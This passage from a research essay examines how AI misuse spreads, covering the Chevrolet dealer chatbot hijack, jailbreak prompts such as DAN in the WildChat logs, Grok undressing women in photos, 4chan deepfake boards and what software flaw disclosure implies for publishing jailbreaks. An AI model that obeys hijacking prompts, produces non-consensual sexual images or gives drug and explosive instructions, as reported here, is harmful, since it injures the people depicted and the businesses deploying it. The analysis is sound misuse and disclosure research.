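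One is that moderation was visible too. *Discord Unveiled* (2025) describes how Discord relies on users to moderate, with rules for each server and bots that help enforce them. Newcomers who saw the rules may have behaved better, as they did in the trial on r/science. Bans may also have deterred people, since a banned subscriber could lose access to a service they had paid for. It is hard to say how much this matters without figures on how many people Midjourney has banned.

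Another possible reason is that harassers had no unwilling audience in Midjourney's channels. A woman whose likeness appeared in one would probably never know, unlike a woman whose photograph Grok altered in her own thread, and the other people in the channel had come to look at art. Someone who wanted to upset her would have had to share the picture elsewhere. This would explain a lack of public harassment, but not a lack of people making sexual pictures for themselves.

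Midjourney and Grok also had different users. Midjourney began as an invitation-only test, and its early members were willing to learn an unfamiliar craft. Grok was already visible to everyone who used X, including people who had never thought of making a picture. This difference must have shrunk as Midjourney grew. It had nearly a million members by the time Oppenlaender's paper came out in 2022.

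The simplest explanation is that early Midjourney wasn't very good at this kind of abuse. Oppenlaender noted in 2022 that users often had to correct faces and bodies with other software, whereas Grok could alter a real photograph convincingly in one step. Midjourney's tools improved later, but its rules apply to hidden pictures as well as public ones. If it reliably refused to undress people, onlookers would have had no successful example to copy. In that case, a private system with the same limits would have been just as safe, and we could learn little about the effect of visibility from Midjourney's record.

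Midjourney could test whether an audience restrains people by comparing how often the same subscribers made forbidden requests before and after they turned on Stealth mode. A rise would be hard to interpret, because some people may turn it on when they already plan to break the rules, while others only want to protect commercial work. But if forbidden requests didn't rise at all, fear of being seen probably wasn't holding many subscribers back.

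People on a public interface see what others there are already doing. On Midjourney this was mostly making art, and on Grok, for about a week, it was largely undressing women in images. Visibility may amplify whichever use is already popular, so making outputs public by default could be harmless on one system and disastrous on another.

### Sora's feed

OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. It worked like a social network in which AI had made all the videos. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) describes how users could remix each other's videos and insert "cameos" (likenesses of real people). Appleosophy's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on its Sora AI Video Creation Tool* (2026) explains that users could also make their own cameo public so that others could put them in videos.

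Remixing made copying even easier on Sora than on X, because users could start from a finished video, whereas someone who saw Grok alter a photograph still had to type a request. Neowin cites estimates that Sora was downloaded 100,000 times on its first day, even though people needed an invitation, and more than a million times soon afterwards.

People soon misused others' likenesses. In October 2025, after users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate asked OpenAI to stop the app from depicting him, and OpenAI did. It also strengthened its protections after the actor Bryan Cranston complained about videos that used his likeness without permission. AP (2026) reported that the app caused alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere. These cases show that people can misuse likenesses on an app with a shared feed, but they don't show how much of the misuse came from people copying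 what they saw, because users could have thought of putting a famous person in a video without seeing an example.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, two days after unveiling more safety tools for it. The decision seems to have been about computing power and business strategy rather than misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that a spokesperson mentioned focus and growing demand for computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of that power. The app had also dropped out of the top 100 on the US iPhone store by January. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, adds that OpenAI was abandoning plans for video in ChatGPT and winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney.

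Sora's website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company also says it will permanently delete users' data after any final chance to export it, which could destroy unusually good evidence. Researchers who study how posts spread usually have to guess who copied whom, but OpenAI presumably recorded which video each remix came from. It could have used those records to measure how far abusive videos spread through remixing, and whether they spread further than harmless ones.

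### A private chatbot and its screenshots

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. The site had a private chat window that ran on ChatGPT. White asked it to write a computer program, and it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White posted screenshots on Mastodon, where they got thousands of likes and reposts. Hours later somebody else copied them to X, where they went viral, and people began visiting the dealer's site to try their own requests. One visitor got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar, though the deal wasn't legally binding.

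Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, noticed the prank the next day, when an automatic alert went off over unusual traffic and an employee found a post about it. The company quickly shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site. The Autopian, a car website, tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the flaw became public and found that they refused nearly everything that wasn't about cars.

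The private interface therefore did not keep the technique private, and the misuse spread about as quickly as it had with the job bot. People could learn as much from White's screenshots as from a public thread, but only because he chose to post them. People have a good reason to share a funny result, but someone who has made an abusive picture of a classmate may prefer to keep quiet.

People also choose which results to share, and people on X saw hardly any of the failed attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, and only a handful of the successful ones. Fullpath (2023) counted 3,000 attempts and said 99% had failed, which leaves about 30 successes. Fullpath had an obvious interest in reporting a high failure rate, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused.

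If those 3,000 exchanges had taken place in public replies, onlookers would have seen about 99 failures for every success, and many might have decided it wasn't worth trying. Screenshots made the technique look far more reliable than it was. Successful hijackings were followed by more attempts and failed ones weren't, so a system that usually refuses could attract more imitators through screenshots of private chats than through public threads. This wouldn't apply to a system like Grok in early January, which granted most requests.

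### Which cases get reported

We know about Tay, the job bot and the Chevrolet chatbot because something went wrong with them. Journalists rarely write about a public bot that answers questions for years without trouble, and the AI Incident Database, which holds reports on all three, collects only incidents. Midjourney is an exception because researchers studied it for other reasons. Case reports can show that misuse sometimes spreads very quickly on a public interface, but not how often.

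News reports also can't show whether public systems are worse than private ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 public chatbots and 20 of 1,000 private ones have a wave of misuse. Journalists can see all 20 public waves, but they hear about only the two private ones where someone posted screenshots. A reader of the news would conclude that public chatbots were ten times as risky, even though the risk was the same.

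Waves seem to be rare, judging by the few clues we have about how many systems never had one. Fullpath's chief executive estimated that several hundred dealers were using its chatbots, but only the one in Watsonville became famous. Willison said in 2022 that he would be very surprised if any GPT-3 bot were safe from the trick that worked on Remoteli.io's. Other bots were presumably just as easy to hijack, but either nobody tried or nobody reported it. An easy technique isn't enough to start a wave, and luck may largely decide which system gets one, as it did with songs in the music market experiment.

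To find out how much visibility adds to misuse, researchers would have to choose which chatbots to study before knowing how much each was misused. They could list every chatbot that companies launched in a given month, note which ones answered in public, and count the misuse on each over the following year. They would need the companies' logs for the private ones.

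## Misuse in private chats and closed groups

Companies rarely let outsiders study logs of private chats. Evidence about private misuse comes instead from four sources, each of which misses different people: conversations that people donated to researchers, AI companies' reports about their own users, chats that became public by accident, and forums where people discuss what they have made.

Even a company with complete logs would have trouble counting misuse. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are abusive, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 abusive conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged conversations would be harmless. Staff could read them, but the text may not show whether the user is writing a novel or stalking someone. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no company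 has any logs.

### Donated conversations

The best-known collection of donated conversations is WildChat, where Piet and colleagues found their 54 real jailbreaks. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

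Two automatic classifiers checked the messages for toxic text. At least one flagged 10.46% of users' messages, and both flagged 3.73%. Spot checks suggested that most messages flagged by only one classifier were toxic. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023. Those models are now long out of date, so these figures are only a historical record.

Toxic text isn't necessarily misuse. An erotic story about invented characters may break a company's rules without hurting a real person. One of the classifiers labelled 88.51% of the toxic messages it found as sexual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34% of the 573,453 English conversations asked for fiction, much of it fan fiction or erotica. Fiction requests made up 71% of the conversations labelled toxic.

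A few people also account for much of the data. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. The toxic share would probably fall too, because so much of the toxic text was fiction.

WildChat was free and required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit material. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger version of the WildChat dataset with about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users behaved more like Copilot's heaviest users than its casual ones, and many of the later conversations seemed to come from software repeatedly sending the same templates. Casual users are therefore scarce in WildChat. People planning serious crimes probably are too, since everyone had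 to click through two notices about data collection before starting. Requests for explicit text may be overrepresented in the logs, and requests for help with fraud or violence may be underrepresented.

### Copied and improvised jailbreaks

Unlike the forum data on jailbreaks, WildChat provides evidence that people used the prompts in private. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in the logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online. DAN had the most users, with 531 people using it 2,337 times. Another prompt had 211 users, who used it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. The seven most common jailbreaks had at most 1,297 users between them, about 0.6% of the addresses in the data.

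DAN produced a toxic reply 16% of the time, compared with 62% for the prompt with 211 users. Some people may have used DAN for requests whose answers wouldn't count as toxic, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, the difference fits the idea that a jailbreak can attract many people because it is famous, while a smaller group keeps using one that works.

Other users improvised ways to break chatbots without anyone asking them to. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for their tactics in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from websites where people try out and compare chatbots. The researchers took conversations that a classifier had flagged and kept the roughly 16,850 requests that also got a harmful answer from a lightly protected model. They read around 200 of these, listed 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 search the rest for those tactics and for new ones. After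 merging similar descriptions, they had 5,688 distinct tactics. The average request combined about six of them.

WildChat contained 3,903 of these tactics and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained 2,526, so only about 740 appeared in both. Private users seem to find many different techniques, although GPT-4 may have inflated the count by describing the same trick in several ways. Not all of these users were ordinary, either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were testing the models, a setting which produces many adversarial and explicit prompts early on.

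### Reports from AI companies

An AI company can analyse all the conversations it stores. In December 2024 Anthropic announced Clio, a system for doing this. A model summarises each conversation without the personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. The results omit groups with very few users to protect privacy. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts' prompts had a similar structure.

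Clio should therefore be good at finding shared techniques, because people who copy the same one form a large group. Someone who invents an unusual technique alone may be in a group too small to appear in the results. Published reports also depend on what companies are willing to discuss. Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although 10% of WildChat's English conversations were sexually explicit. The companies may have put it under a broader heading, such as content creation.

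The companies also publish case studies of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Several involved organised groups. CyberScoop mentions a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that sounded more like a native speaker's. People in such groups can presumably learn techniques from their colleagues, so they don't need public threads.

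Some offenders sell their methods as a product. Anthropic (2025) reported on an AI-powered romance scam bot, a store for stolen card details, and services that create false identities. Customers may never write a prompt themselves, and the AI company could see all their activity under one account.

These cases are a poor guide to how much private misuse is organised. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A man who asks for one degrading story about his ex-wife and never returns is unlikely to become a case study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders seldom stay on one platform and may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each company may then see only a harmless-looking part of it.

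A larger Anthropic dataset might help. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate their work rather than for their technical skill. If so, a beginner who gets hold of someone else's workflow could do a lot of damage. Anthropic could check how often this happens by comparing the wording of prompts across the accounts, much as Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks from forums into families.

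### Chats exposed by accident

Shared conversations from both Grok and ChatGPT appeared in Google search results in 2025. Forbes counted more than 370,000 from Grok. ChatGPT users who created a share link could tick a box that let search engines list the page, and Google listed thousands of these conversations before OpenAI withdrew the option that summer. The Meta AI app had a public feed called Discover, where some users seem to have posted medical and legal questions without realising that strangers could read them.

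Journalists found some misuse in these chats, including instructions from Grok for making drugs and explosives. But the chats come only from people who pressed a share or post button, and people who want to hide misuse have little reason to share their chats.

Zhao and colleagues ran the same classifier on two datasets. It flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The users differed in other ways, and the ShareGPT data may have been cleaned before release. Still, the nearly 40-fold gap suggests that people seldom share conversations with flagged messages. Chats that become public can prove that a chatbot gave a harmful answer, but probably make such answers look much rarer than they are.

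### Requests on 4chan

Forums show more clearly what people want to make, at least for sexual images. 4chan's Adult Requests board is public, so it isn't strictly a closed group, but its threads soon disappear and few outsiders read them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 41 days of archived threads from early 2026 and identified 16,876 requests for AI-made sexual images and videos. It found that about 75% of requests on the board targeted non-celebrities.

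The researchers used face recognition to check whether the person in each request later appeared in a sexual image or video in the same thread. This happened for 22.6% of requests. The true share is probably higher, because the software misses unclear faces and some requesters may have received the images privately.

*It Takes a Forum* found a much lower figure on a different 4chan board, where 3.7% of requests were fulfilled. It counted only direct replies, whereas the face-matching study searched the whole thread. The boards also serve different purposes, since the one in *It Takes a Forum* is mainly for people who make the images themselves.

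*From Celebrities to Anyone* gives three reasons why outsiders overlook the abuse of private people. First, each private person appears in only a few items, while the 50 most common celebrities accounted for 38% of the celebrity material, so a journalist can easily notice that somebody is targeting them. Second, images of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, while the study found material about one celebrity in 38 threads. Third, celebrities attract press coverage and can often afford help, while other victims may keep quiet to protect their privacy.

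AI companies can't fill this gap, because most of the material seems to come from models that people can download and run themselves. One family of open models produced 42% of the fully synthetic images, and another open model produced two thirds of the videos. The 4chan data also don't include people who use a commercial "undressing" service or a private chatbot and never post the result.

### Where people go after a ban

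Websites have repeatedly closed the places where people share these images or the tools for making them. When Reddit banned its deepfakes community in 2018, many members moved to a new site called MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. There is more evidence about whether users moved elsewhere after this ban than after Reddit's later ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

In April or May 2025 (sources disagree on the month), Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, banned models that depict real people. *It Takes a Forum* found that 4chan users mentioned models, guides and other resources more often that July and August. One user complained in July that people now had to make their own private models of celebrities.

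This looks like displacement, but the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so we don't know how often people mentioned these resources beforehand. June also has only 22 days of data, which would make July look busier in monthly totals.

There is better evidence that the files survived. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 404 Media report that users put more than 5,000 of the models from Civitai on another site, Hugging Face. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that nearly all the sexual models shared on the Adult Requests board came from a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

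*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested for displacement on a larger scale. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later, MrDeepFakes shut down after losing a service provider. The researchers treated these as one event and measured what happened on 4chan and two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B.

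They used a method called synthetic control. For each section devoted to fake sexual images, they built a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracked the fake-image section before the event. The estimated effect in week t is then

gap(t) = y(t) − (w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t))

where y is the activity in the fake-image section, the x's are the activity in the other sections, and the weights w add up to 1. To see whether chance could explain a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the event had targeted it.

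| Section | Average gap in weekly posts | Average gap in newly active contributors | Larger break than in every comparison section? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous | Yes |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | +111 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | Not reliable | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | Not reliable | No |

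Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mainly moved the activity elsewhere. The rise is clear, but much of it was probably new activity. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, which was open for about seven years, or roughly 130 posts a week. If all its users had moved to Website A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of Website A's 737 extra posts. MrDeepFakes may have been busier by the end, which would make that share larger.

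AI tools were also improving at the time, which would have helped the fake-image sections more than the other pornographic sections. Activity on Website A began to pull ahead in March, before the vote, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. We therefore can't rule out that these sections would have grown even faster without the law and the shutdown. The study measured posts and contributors, so it doesn't show whether casual visitors to MrDeepFakes followed the others or gave up.

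On Reddit, one company's change to its referral terms did seem to reduce promotion. Its "undressing" app, the most mentioned in *It Takes a Forum*, had been rewarding users with credits for referrals. In October 2025 the company changed its terms so that it could cancel those credits, and mentions of the app fell sharply. Some users moved to other apps, but people who had promoted it only for the credits had less reason to continue.

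### What closed groups offer their members

Closed groups have much smaller audiences than public threads. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes a Telegram channel where thousands of people worked to get around Grok's restrictions in January 2026. By comparison, a single altered picture on X had more than 120,000 views in May 2025. Newcomers must first find a closed group, and many of their requests go unanswered, but those who stay get more help than they would from reading a public thread.

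Some of that help is teaching. *It Takes a Forum* identified 172 named users who posted sexual images. Of these, 71 had begun in some other role, usually by joining the discussion, and 40 of the 71 had interacted with somebody who taught others before they posted their first images. This doesn't prove that the lessons turned them into creators. The most talkative members would meet teachers anyway, and we would need to know how many people talked to a teacher but never posted an image. The named users may also not be typical, because more than 95% of posts were anonymous.

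People who use a chatbot alone don't seem to change much. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Copilot users over six months and found that individuals mostly kept their early habits, even as the mix of users changed. They weren't studying misuse, but if misusers are similar, most won't progress to difficult techniques without help. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 17 of the 61 most active named image-makers gave practical advice. Groups also supply tools. *It Takes a Forum* found that members posted links to the same guides whenever they started a new thread, so beginners didn't have to search for them.

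The most active image-makers may also increase demand. The 61 accounts posted about a fifth of all the material, and the most productive user posted 780 items. Requests peaked when that user opened new threads, although some requesters might otherwise have asked elsewhere. A few image-makers set conditions, such as accepting only private people as targets or favouring requests that named the target and explained how the requester knew her. Requesters who included these details gave a stranger information that could be used to harass the target.

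Members also approve of each other's work. *It Takes a Forum* found that about 90% of reactions to a shared model were positive. Members disapproved mainly of commercial "undressing" apps, which drew negative reactions 30% of the time, apparently because members preferred tools they could customise. A newcomer would therefore see several people arguing about which tool to use and hardly anyone objecting to the abuse. According to Centola and Macy's theory, this kind of reinforcement helps shameful behaviour spread.

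On X, women could see what strangers had done to their photographs, and some people condemned the requests. In a closed group, the target isn't there to complain, and the moderators may not help. One 4chan user in *It Takes a Forum* said moderators had been banning the people who reported a rule-breaker. Some experienced members shared their most extreme images only on Session, an encrypted messaging app, partly because they thought US law didn't reach it.

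Such members wrote 8% of the posts but made 34% of the references to Session. If they move their teaching there too, AI companies will have to learn about new techniques from informants or wait for the techniques to appear in their own logs.

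## Publishing a flaw: software security and AI practice

Someone who discovers a new way to misuse a chatbot can post it online, report it privately to the company or keep it secret. People who find flaws in ordinary software have argued over the same choice for decades. Unlike outsiders who study AI misuse, they have data on how attackers behaved before and after someone published a technique.

### Full and coordinated disclosure

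*Full disclosure* means publishing a flaw to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the system's maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how people shared software flaws through email lists and online magazines in the late 1980s and 1990s. Security experts now more often report a flaw to the maker through a formal programme and describe it to the public in a research paper.

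Stewart and Cross (2013) summarise the dispute. Supporters of full disclosure say that it lets users see exactly what is wrong and protect themselves immediately, and that it forces makers to produce a fix instead of ignoring the problem or calling it hypothetical. Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that the details help attackers, so researchers should wait to publish them until an update is available.

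Most people on both sides of the disclosure debate expect publishing a flaw to increase attacks. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, point out that supporters of full disclosure count on this, because more attacks give the software's maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. The two sides disagree over whether a faster fix is worth the extra attacks.

Whether publishing a flaw reduces misuse depends heavily on how fast the company would fix it after a private report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misuse a flaw 20 times a day while it is secret and 500 times a day after publication. If the company takes 90 days to fix a privately reported flaw, there will be 1,800 misuses. If publication would make it fix the flaw in three days, there will be 1,500, so publishing is slightly better. But if the company would fix a privately reported flaw in two weeks,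 there will be only 280 misuses without publication.

A researcher usually can't know in advance whether a company will act promptly, so it helps to set a deadline. This gives a responsible company time to act and limits how long a slow one can delay. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, also lists reasons to publish earlier than planned. These include evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or a maker that doesn't reply, acts in bad faith or denies the flaw exists.

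### Two ways of publishing the same kind of flaw

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that went through coordinated disclosure, which they call limited disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems monitor a firm's network and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. According to Bhattacharya's summary, the alerts came from a security company's clients in 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them to the flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database.

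They treated each attack as an innovation spreading through a population. The logistic curve, a common S-shaped curve, illustrates what disclosure might change:

N(t) = P / (1 + e^(−R(t − D)))

Here N(t) is the number of firms that have suffered the attack by day t, P is the number of firms the attack eventually reaches, R is how fast it spreads, and D is the day it reaches half of P. Full disclosure could make the attack arrive sooner (a lower D), spread faster (a higher R) or reach more firms (a higher P).

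Mitra and Ransbotham used non-linear regression, which can fit curves of this kind. They also used a Cox model, as Aral and Walker did for their film app. It can estimate how much full disclosure multiplies a firm's chance of suffering its first attack on a given day. Their third model was a Poisson model, which suits counts such as the total number of attacks.

Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks started and stopped sooner. An earlier version of the study, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), reported a slight increase in the number of targets and a slight fall in the number of attacks. Full disclosure therefore seems to have mainly affected the timing of attacks.

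The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm, because one successful attack can badly disrupt a firm and early attacks arrive before many firms have protected themselves. Full disclosure also had a greater effect when people reported more flaws, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders.

In an article for LSE Business Review, the two researchers infer that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, because attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working. According to a listener's notes on a 2011 talk about the research, posted on the blog rud.is, software makers fixed flaws faster when they were disclosed immediately. In the same notes, the speaker warns that the data didn't support immediate disclosure for every flaw.

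Nobody randomised how people disclosed these flaws. Some people may have chosen full disclosure for the flaws most useful to attackers, or for makers who had ignored them before. Publication may also help security companies detect attacks, so some of the apparent early attacks could be ones their systems would otherwise have missed.

### Attacks after a patch

Attackers can also learn from a software patch, because it shows which part of a program the maker had to change. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tested the effects of publication and patching with 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They recorded the traffic for nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, searched it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws, and found attacks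 on only 44 of them.

They sorted the flaws into secret ones, published ones without a patch, and patched ones, and compared how the number of attacks on each group changed between periods. On average, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day, patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48, and patching a secret flaw added 0.25. The last figure could easily be due to chance.

The first two figures seem to depend on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws averaged 2.24 a day in the third period and 0.28 in the fourth, a fall of 1.96, but the calculation treats this as a rise. Correcting the sign would cut the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day, and the estimated effect of patching a public flaw to almost zero.

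The paper's regressions are inconclusive. In one, which compares each flaw with itself over time, attacks per day rise by 0.11 after publication and by another 0.17 after a patch. Another, which also accounts for the time since publication and since the patch, estimates that patching a public flaw prevents about 31 attacks per day on each computer. That is hard to believe, because unpatched public flaws drew an average of only 0.45.

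The delays before the first attack give a simpler reason to think that patches inform attackers. When a flaw became public with a patch, the first attack came after an average of 16 days, compared with 40 days when it became public without one. Attackers benefit from this information largely because many people don't install patches immediately.

### When a secret flaw becomes public

Bilge and Dumitras studied *zero-day attacks*, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. Using records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software, they identified malicious files that exploited flaws since made public and checked when people had first downloaded those files. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. For 15 of the 18, the attacks had hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

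After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting these flaws appeared each day. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as a rise in attacks of up to 100,000-fold. But they counted distinct files rather than attacks, and an attacker can repackage one program as many files. They doubt that repackaging explains the whole rise. Their method may also have missed early files that had stopped circulating by the time Symantec's software could recognise them.

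Before disclosure, a few people quietly used these flaws on a small number of targets, much as they would a technique that stays in a closed group. Afterwards, many more people seem to have started using them.

Most flaws never attract that much interest. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. After the launch in April 2026, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms without access. Yet attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws these firms disclosed each month within three months, both before and after the launch.

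A lack of instructions doesn't explain this result, because the number of these flaws with publicly available exploit code, which demonstrates how to use a flaw, rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk says we would expect the result if attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. The estimates rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change.

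| Study | Comparison | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Ransbotham | Full and limited disclosure | Alerts at 960 firms | Faster spread to more firms, but a similar total |
| Arora and colleagues | Secret, published and patched flaws | Attacks on 14 decoy computers | More attacks after publication, and a faster first attack when a patch came with it |
| Bilge and Dumitras | 18 flaws before and after disclosure | Different malicious files | 183 to 85,000 more files a day after disclosure |
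| Mosk | Firms with and without early access to an AI model | Flaws that attackers exploited | Many more disclosures, but no clear change in the number exploited |

The huge rise that Bilge and Dumitras report is compatible with the unchanged total that Mitra and Ransbotham found. Bilge and Dumitras compared flaws before and after they became public, whereas the flaws that Mitra and Ransbotham studied all became public, but in different ways. Making a flaw public can attract many attackers, even if the way it becomes public mostly affects when they arrive. Bilge and Dumitras also started with flaws that attackers already valued, while Mosk counted every flaw that the firms disclosed, most of which attackers ignored.

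For AI, this suggests that publishing 100 jailbreaks would produce far fewer than 100 waves of misuse. But researchers can't easily predict which jailbreaks would become widely used, so they can't assume that any particular one is safe to post.

### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

Attackers who learn about a flaw from a software patch can still target people who haven't installed it, but users don't have to install updates to a hosted chatbot. Publishing a flaw after the fix should therefore be safer for a hosted model than for ordinary software, as long as the fix works and the company doesn't leave an older version running.

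A company's fix for a jailbreak is often only partial. It may block the original prompt but not a slightly altered version, as Shen and colleagues found with OpenAI's fix. Publishing the original prompt would then give readers a good starting point for a new jailbreak. Before publishing, a researcher would need to know whether the company had fixed the underlying weakness or had only made its filter recognise the prompt's text.

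Waiting to publish a flaw until it is fixed is less useful when people have downloaded the model, because they can keep the old version and its flaws indefinitely. But they can often also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so a published jailbreak may add little to what they can already do.

Some jailbreaks also work on other companies' models, so publishing one after a single company has fixed it may still be too early. Telling every company that might have the flaw would reduce this risk, but it would also mean more people could leak it.

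Software flaws and AI misuse differ most in who can act on a warning. A firm that hears about a flaw in its email server can switch the server off or block suspicious traffic. A woman who hears that a chatbot will undress people in photographs can do very little, short of removing her pictures from the internet, because the abuser is the one using the chatbot. Full disclosure therefore loses much of its benefit here, and the remaining benefit is mostly pressure on the AI company. There are exceptions. If strangers can hijack a business's customer service bot, the business can take the bot offline, as Remoteli.io did.

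Chatbot misuse is also easier to copy than a software attack. In Arora and colleagues' data, the first attack on an unpatched flaw came an average of 40 days after publication, while 4chan users apparently passed on Tay's repeating feature within five minutes of its discovery. A full jailbreak prompt is like exploit code, since people can use it without understanding why it works, but many more people can paste a prompt than can run exploit code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports research finding that attackers stay ahead of defenders for 98 days when exploit code comes out before a patch. A hosted chatbot's maker could end that lead much sooner, but only if it acted.

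### The case for telling people anyway

The best argument for openness is that secrecy often fails. In the LSE article, Ransbotham and Mitra give four reasons why software makers can't tell only trustworthy people about a flaw. It isn't always clear who is trustworthy, secrets leak, fixes take time to reach everyone, and some attackers may already have found the flaw. The last reason is especially strong when a chatbot will do something abusive in response to a plain request, because anyone can discover that by asking.

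Hall and colleagues trace the wider case for openness to the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but they think relying on secrecy is dangerous. The weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack, and papers about attacks teach other designers what to avoid.

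This argument is weaker for chatbots, because nobody has yet shown how to build one that no prompt can mislead. Kerckhoffs could ask for a better code, but a chatbot company that learns of a new jailbreak may only be able to block it and wait for the next. Still, outside scrutiny can show that a company's safeguards are worse than it admits. If the Reuters reporters who tested Grok's private chatbot in January 2026 had shared their findings only with xAI, users and regulators would have known little about what the company had fixed.

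Private complaints can also fail, as they did in May 2025, when Grok began to refuse undressing requests only after a press report. But publicity isn't reliable either, since X reacted much more slowly to the surge in January 2026. Full disclosure is worth the risk only if the company responds to pressure.

### Reporting flaws to AI companies

A *bug bounty* is a programme in which a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. AI companies have extended the idea from conventional software bugs to the behaviour of their models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, cites Anthropic's August 2024 announcement that it was expanding its model safety bounty, as well as a separate bounty programme for generative AI.

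A bounty's confidentiality terms can matter as much as its payments. A bounty supports coordinated disclosure if the researcher agrees to stay silent only until the company has had a reasonable time to fix the flaw. If the silence has no end date, the company can pay for the report, leave the flaw unfixed and prevent the researcher from warning anyone. A fair agreement would let the researcher publish at least a general description after a fixed period, and tell other companies whose models may have the same flaw.

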